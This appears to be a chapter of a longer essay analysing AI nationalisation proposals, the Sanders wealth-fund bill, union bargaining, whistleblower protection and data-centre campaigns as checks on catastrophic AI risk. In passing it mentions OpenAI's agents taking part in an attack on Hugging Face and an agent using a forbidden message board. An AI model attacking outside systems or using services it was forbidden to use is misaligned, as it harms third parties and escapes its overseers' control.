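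The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The bill would not cover a laboratory that had built a dangerous model but sold too little to reach the $200 million threshold.

AI companies with other businesses would first have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Google, for example, would have to split off its AI business. No company with a non-AI business could hold an AI company. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic. The separated AI business could keep its chips, data centres and models together, so this separation differs from the one antitrust scholars recommend.

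Each AI company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares until the fund held half of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund without payment, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later gave 10 million shares to its staff would owe the fund another 10 million. A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty calculated at 60 per cent instead of 50. Some analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a company that moved its legal home overseas as American if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States, but it couldn't stop investors from founding new companies elsewhere.

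A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the fund's votes. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in an AI company. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting these goals before profit.

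Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

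If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, all of it is worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were then approaching $1 trillion each, so most of that total must come from chipmakers and data-centre owners. Nvidia alone was worth about $5 trillion.

The $350 billion a year would be harder to collect than the shares. The fund wouldn't have to sell shares to make the payments, and selling them would reduce its voting power. If the money came only from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private owners would receive the other half. That is about as much as investors planned to put into the AI industry in 2026, according to Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies would need to become much more profitable, borrow heavily or invest less. Investing less might slow the AI race, but Sanders presents the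 dividend as a way to share wealth.

Payments would also vary. Sanders's model is Alaska, whose oil fund has paid residents a dividend for decades. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 the next year and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, but people who relied on the payments would receive less.

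The bill, now numbered S. 4825, has made no visible progress. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and in August BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action and Sanders as the only sponsor. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control, though the general idea of sharing AI profits with the public had support within the industry. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and demanded immediate action (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

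### Nationalising and democratising

The proposal started an argument in the socialist magazine Jacobin. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* supports Sanders and argues that the case for going further is stronger than most people realise. Technology executives predict that AI will destroy a huge share of existing jobs. If they are right, the article says, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to their companies. Dustin Guastella, who wrote the magazine's case for nationalising AI, says that the public built the technology, because companies trained it on humanity's collective work. He also expects the AI boom to end in a crash. He wants any rescue of AI companies to lead to nationalisation, unlike the 2008 rescue of failing banks, which the US government left in private hands.

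Others on the left think that a change of shareholders would make very little difference. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that investors pay for AI to cheapen and deskill labour, and that this would still be its purpose if the state held half the shares. It calls for a socialist movement against AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) objects that the same executives would still run the companies for profit, with the state as "a junior partner", and that workers would have no say in decisions.

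Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* takes a position between these. It supports public ownership but calls it "pure fantasy" to assume that state control would make AI reflect what the public wants, and points out that Trump also favours government stakes. It argues that elected officials alone shouldn't govern AI, and that power over it should go to the people whose lives it changes, including workers whose jobs are at risk. The article also discusses Cecilia Rikap, another contributor, who thinks an American scheme would be unjust to the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models. She wants international democratic control.

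If the people affected should decide, Rikap's international version fits catastrophic risk better than a purely American one. An Ohio employer's purchase of a chatbot may affect a worker in Ohio more than a worker in Lagos, but extinction would kill them both. However, international control is also the hardest version to set up, and nobody in this debate has shown how it could happen within a few years.

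Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes purpose trusts instead of state ownership. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim rather than for particular people. Several trusts could own AI for different aims, so no government would control all of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust and elects most of the company's board, but Anthropic still withdrew its promise to pause. This only partly tests the idea, because Anthropic also has ordinary shareholders who expect a profit.

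### Energy taxes and a public competitor

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but dislike his method. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they argue that a state with shares in AI companies profits from their growth. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia shares would also double in value, and its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would then have a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into places where it doesn't belong.

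They take Norway as their main example. Its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns shares in many oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them any greener. However, the fund usually owns only one or two per cent of each company, so it couldn't have forced a change. A better example is Equinor, an oil company in which the Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the shares. Norway could stop Equinor from drilling, but Equinor's profits help pay for Norwegian public services.

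They make a similar point about American public pension funds, whose managers have a legal duty to earn money for retired workers. That applies less to the Sanders bill, under which the fund's directors could put public safety before profit. But the bill would also entitle every American to a payment that rises with the value of AI companies. A commissioner who held back a profitable model for six months would cut everybody's payment, and the voters who lost money might not believe the model was dangerous.

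Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather pursue the senator's two goals separately. To share the wealth, they suggest a tax on data centres' energy use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. The conflict of interest would remain, because a government that taxes data centres also collects more when companies build more of them. But an energy tax, unlike a government shareholding, makes large training runs more expensive.

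To influence how companies develop AI, they propose public models that private ones would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is the Swiss model Apertus. Public servants and university researchers built it with appropriately licensed data, using public supercomputers powered by renewable energy. It is far more transparent than the leading American models but doesn't seriously compete with them on performance.

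*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), published in August, went further and proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. The proposal is consistent with what Schneier and Sanders wrote in June, because an agency without shareholders has no share price to protect. But Anthropic's November listing showed that investors hadn't abandoned it.

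The law professors whose work inspired the Sanders bill defend shareholding as a way to give the public a voice. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, add that governments can collect taxes in forms other than cash. In 1929 the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. Half of a company is a much bigger demand, and its owners would probably argue in court that the government was seizing their property without compensation.

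### Joining state power to corporate power

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Senator Bernie Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Critics on the right fear that public ownership would fuse state and corporate power, since officials could use the companies for political ends and the companies could expect favours in return. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects regulatory capture and cronyism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that authoritarian governments also run sovereign wealth funds, and that Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's to pay for his war in Ukraine. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* adds that Norway and Alaska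 built their funds from resources the state already controlled, without seizing half of any company or choosing directors to set its research priorities.

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that his administration has bought stakes in more than twenty companies in his second term, and a column reposted by OccupySF lists U.S. Steel and Westinghouse among them. The column quotes the socialist Michael Harrington as saying that "any idiot can nationalize a company". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* reports that Trump said in June 2026 that his and Sanders's economic views "aren't that far apart". Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said he had been telling his peers for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026).

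Trump's approach differs from the Sanders bill. Sam Altman met Sanders and accepted some public ownership in principle, though not half. Trump and Altman then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the government to negotiate non-voting stakes in private, in return for favours, such as lighter regulation, that the public may never learn about. A later president could also cancel the agreements. The fusion objection therefore applies at least as strongly to Trump's version, which has no independent commission.

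But the commission might not stay independent. Under the bill, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection in March 2025, and Trump dismissed two of them anyway. If one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would also write all the lists of candidates, although at least three of the seven members would have to come from outside the party.

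The government can intervene in AI companies without owning shares in them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention, for example, that the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline at short notice. Ownership would also give officials a financial interest in what the companies do and perhaps access to their internal plans. This could help a president who wanted to protect the public, but it could also help one who wanted obedient AI, which Forethought fears a head of state could use in a coup.

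### Would a public owner stop a dangerous training run?

The answer depends on whether the owner has the power to stop one and, if so, whether it would want to. The table compares the four forms, starting with the weakest.

| Form | Power over a private company's training | New reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | None | Dividends and share prices |
| Public AI system | None, except by winning customers | Keeping up with private models |
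| Voting stake | Can block what needs its approval | Dividends and share prices |
| Full nationalisation | Complete, in the companies the state owns | Military advantage, and revenue if the state sells AI |

A passive stake probably makes catastrophe slightly more likely. The government can't stop anything by owning the shares, and it loses money if a safety rule reduces profits.

A public AI system that stayed behind the frontier, as Apertus does, would do little harm, but it wouldn't put much pressure on the leading companies either. It might still help indirectly, because a government with its own engineers could better judge companies' safety claims and could study failures on a model it fully controls. If politicians insisted on matching the best private models, though, they would add another competitor to the race.

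The voting stake in the Sanders bill gives the public less control than "50 per cent" suggests. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a proposal that needed a majority but couldn't pass one of its own. Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs, and managers may not ask the board either. The commission's directors would first need a rule requiring board approval for large runs, and they couldn't adopt it without other directors' support. In his essay, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each board, but the bill provides only as many seats as the shares allow. The bill would also give the fund half of every class of stock, so Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second copy of its co-founders' special share, and two shares can't each carry 50.1 per cent of the votes.

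Even with enough votes, stopping one company would leave its rivals free to continue. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct, although an owner with half of every AI company seems ideally placed to slow them all down together. This ban sensibly prevents price-fixing, but it would probably also rule out a joint delay in releasing models. The Washington Examiner predicts that companies with the same government shareholder would act in concert anyway, and American Action Forum, another critic on the right, complains that government directors would slow the "rapid pace of innovation". Someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome both outcomes. Congress could make the bill more useful for slowing AI development by allowing coordinated safety pauses, with every vote published.

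Whether an owner would want to stop depends on which gains and losses it counts. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early. The early release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankrupting the company and doing $20 trillion of damage to everybody else. The owners' expected loss is $1 billion, so releasing early is worth $9 billion to them. A public fund that owns half the company and cares only about its investment gains $4.5 billion, so it also wants an early release. If the fund also counts the expected damage to everybody else, which is $20 billion, it ends up $15.5 billion worse off and should vote to wait. Now suppose the president thinks an early release would give the armed forces an advantage worth $30 billion. By his reckoning the country is $14.5 billion better off, so he tells the fund to vote for the early release.

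All the figures are invented, but the same fund could plausibly act like any of these owners. The goals written into the Sanders bill favour waiting. The annual payments would make voters care about the fund's value, and a president who cared most about military advantage could use the appointments to influence the fund's votes.

Full nationalisation would solve the problem of power, because a state that owned every American frontier company could cancel any training run in the country without being overtaken by a domestic rival. Nationalising only one company would leave the others competing. Schneier and Sanders think that public laboratories could share their work and limit training to what benefits the public, instead of holding "perpetually dueling training runs". They also want these laboratories to give up trying to replace humans with artificial general intelligence. A laboratory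 with that policy would be much safer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but mostly because it would not be trying to build the same technology. Public ownership would not solve alignment, so a state laboratory that did pursue artificial general intelligence would still need the researchers whom longtermists now fund.

A law could also stop a training run without changing who owns the company. The advantage of public ownership is mainly information. A public director at OpenAI could have asked about the June warnings before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, assuming somebody had told the board about them. Embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports would provide some of the same information with far less political difficulty. Public ownership therefore adds most where a company would hide a danger from inspectors, or where the technology changes faster than regulators can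 write rules.

The military motive is harder to deal with because it doesn't depend on profit. *AI Nationalism* (2018), by the investor Ian Hogarth, suggested that the country that invested earliest and most aggressively in AI might gain military supremacy. Frazier's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025) warned that governments racing to control AI were putting military power ahead of human welfare. American companies already use this rivalry to their advantage. The AI Now Institute describes how talk of an arms race with China makes any restraint on them look unpatriotic. If the state owned the companies, generals and ministers could make the same argument for speed, and they would also control the laboratories.

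Schneier and Sanders cite the national laboratories as proof that public research can succeed. Some of those laboratories designed America's nuclear weapons. They and their Soviet competitors were publicly owned, but by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them. The arsenals shrank after the governments signed treaties to reduce them. Public ownership of AI might make a similar treaty easier to carry out, because a government can stop its own laboratory without having to persuade or sue a private owner. Without such a treaty, a state that feared falling behind would have much the same reason to hurry as OpenAI has now.

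## Worker power over AI

Workers can restrain a company without the state owning any of it. People whose jobs are changed by AI can bargain over how their employers use it. People who build AI can refuse to work on a system, warn outsiders about it or organise to demand changes. Either kind of worker pressure would support premise 5, the case for confronting corporate power, if it could make a catastrophe much less likely.

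### The deskilling argument

The socialists who argued against nationalising AI in July 2026 began with the source of workers' bargaining power. In Jacobin's version of the argument, employers pay workers for their knowledge and skills, and workers can hold out for more only while employers have no cheaper way to get that knowledge and those skills. Investors spend billions on AI because they expect it to provide them more cheaply. A company can then turn a skilled job into an unskilled one at a computer, pay less for it and keep the difference.

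Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer employs 100 claims assessors at $80,000 each. It buys AI software for $500,000 a year and replaces them with 100 people at $45,000 who check the software's decisions. The wage bill falls by $3.5 million a year, and the insurer keeps $3 million of that after paying for the software. If the public owned half of the software company, it would receive at most $250,000 a year from the sale.

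A public owner might tell the software company to make tools that help assessors instead of replacing them. But the insurer would still be private and would prefer the version that cuts wages. The argument is therefore a fairly strong reason to think that public ownership of AI companies won't protect jobs. It has little bearing on catastrophe, since it applies equally to AI that works perfectly.

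It also doesn't follow that workers should oppose AI altogether. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* says the English craftsmen who smashed weaving machines objected to how a few owners were using the machines, not to the machines themselves. Unions have mostly taken this view of AI and tried to negotiate the terms of its use.

### What unions have won

Hollywood's screenwriters won some of the first detailed terms on AI in 2023, after a long strike. Under the rules described in the Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated script and pay only the smaller fee for a rewrite, because the writer counts as the script's first author. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material comes from it. But the agreement didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned, as Fortune (2023) reported. The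 union only reserved the right to argue that this was illegal.

The writers' 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms. It also requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can then ask to discuss payment. Actors ratified their own four-year deal in June. According to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers say they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". A union will struggle to enforce a statement of intention with such a vague exception.

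Workers can use a contract to get an AI system withdrawn, as journalists at Politico have shown. Their 2024 contract required management to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools, negotiate over them and keep them under human oversight. Management introduced two tools without meeting these conditions, and both published errors without an editor checking the text. The union complained in August 2024, an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025, and Politico later agreed to shut both tools down, according to the union's own account in NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The ruling alone took 15 months, and a frontier AI company can release several new models in that time.

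Few workers have such protection. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2 per cent of American workers in 2025, and only 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations. In a survey of 1,634 union members for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 per cent said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 4 per cent of American workers have such a clause. The share could be higher, because more than 40 per cent of those surveyed didn't know what their contract contained.

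### Works councils and California's new law

German workers have rights over AI that don't depend on a union contract. Employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce any technical system that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) says that almost every IT system collects data about identifiable people, so the right covers most workplace AI, and that negotiations typically take months.

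Employers can sometimes avoid these negotiations. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court found that a works council had no right to block a company from encouraging employees to use ChatGPT voluntarily and sending them guidelines. Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* infers that works councils have no such right over voluntary use through employees' private accounts.

California regulates some uses of AI for all employees, whether or not they have a union. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which from July 2027 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person check the decision against other evidence and must notify the worker. The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. In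 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

The Act limits how employers can use AI to judge workers, but it doesn't stop them from replacing workers with AI. A manager can still dismiss a whole department because AI now does its work, as long as a human makes the decision. Another new California law requires employers to disclose when AI is replacing workers in the notices they already have to give before mass layoffs. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* says these notices must identify the affected jobs and the type of technology replacing them.

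### Why bargaining doesn't reach the laboratory

None of these measures would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own models, so no other employer had to introduce them and no union could demand notice. A works council at OpenAI could have asked whether a system monitored its staff, but it couldn't have used that right to stop a training run. The writers' clause on licensing does concern training, but the union can only use it to discuss money and can't refuse.

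Bargaining could still slow AI development indirectly. If employers took months to introduce each new system, AI companies would earn less from it and might have less to spend on the next one. The effect is probably small now because so few workers are covered. Bargaining would matter more for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but unions would need to win strong terms while employers still need their members' work.

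### "Pacing the Frontier"

People who work at AI companies are much closer to the decisions that affect catastrophic risk. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

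The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thought this allowed so many people to sign, since they could disagree about how dangerous AI was and whether it was time to act. Some signatories had serious doubts about deliberate pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google said it would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

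The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and several Anthropic co-founders, including Amodei. The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 names. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

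The letter is therefore weak evidence of worker power. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to defy their employers to sign it, and one signatory was an employer. Nobody threatened to stop work if the government did nothing. The letter does show that many people who build AI would accept a slowdown if their competitors had to slow down too.

OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown came within two months of the letter, though the letter's contribution to either is hard to determine. The voluntary White House accord falls well short of an international effort to build the tools the signatories asked for.

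### Protection for whistleblowers

An earlier letter, from 2024, involved more personal risk. In it, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over safety, and six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

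California's SB 53 now gives some of these employees legal protection. A developer can't punish staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These staff are also protected if they report violations of SB 53.

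This protects early warnings less well than late ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI employee who saw an agent using a forbidden message board might have worried, but would have struggled to show that it put 50 lives at risk. An engineer who did not work on safety might have had no protection at all. Even a well-protected whistleblower can only supply information, and someone else must be able and willing to stop the training run.

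### How much leverage AI developers have

AI developers can also refuse to work, which puts more direct pressure on a company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work and the Pentagon still got the software.

The most dramatic use of staff power at a frontier AI company helped keep the company on its existing course. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, which it did. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. They may also have trusted him or disliked how the board had treated him, but their shares gave them a strong reason to want the company to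 carry on as before.

Owning shares may also explain why employees ask for all the companies to slow down together. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic owns 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million at the listing price of $83. If Anthropic stops training alone and rivals overtake it, the price might fall by 30 per cent and cost her about $1.2 million. If all the companies slow down and the price falls by 5 per cent, she loses about $200,000. The percentages are invented, but a coordinated pause would probably cost her less than a strike at her own company. Pledging some of her shares to charity wouldn't remove this conflict of interest if she wanted the charity to receive as much as possible.

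A union with members at several AI companies might be able to organise a joint pause in training. American antitrust law mostly exempts unions that act in their members' own interests, so workers may have more freedom than their employers to agree on a joint stoppage. But the exemption is weaker if a union colludes with employers, and labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions more clearly than strikes over what a company builds. Senior researchers who count as managers would have even less protection. No such union exists at the frontier companies, and one that planned to stop training would have to recruit people who make a lot of money from continuing it.

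It would also have to move quickly, because a strike stops less of a laboratory's research as AI agents do more of it. If agents do nine tenths of the research, even a complete strike stops only a tenth, and managers may be able to wait until the strikers give up. This is the deskilling argument applied to the people who build AI. Their knowledge gives them leverage only until their employer can get it more cheaply from the AI they are helping to build.

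### Campaigns against data centres

Residents who campaign against data centres get their power from planning rules, elections and control over water and electricity, rather than from their labour. Workers may even oppose these campaigns, since construction unions often welcome the jobs. But companies need data centres to train models as well as to sell them, so the campaigns can affect training, which most workplace agreements don't.

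Campaigns against data centre construction became a national movement in 2026, with protests across the United States on 18 July. In *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy*, Kampf-Lassin describes them as part of a broader effort to make AI serve the public. New York's temporary halt to construction is the movement's largest clear success. Local victories can be less complete. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring Project Blue, a large data centre, within the city, but the developer then pursued it outside the city limits.

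A campaign that only moves a data centre to another site doesn't reduce the computing power available for training. If enough places refused data centres, building them would become slower and more expensive everywhere, which could slow the AI race. But a company short of computing power decides what to cut, and it might serve fewer customers or run fewer safety tests before it gave up training its next model.
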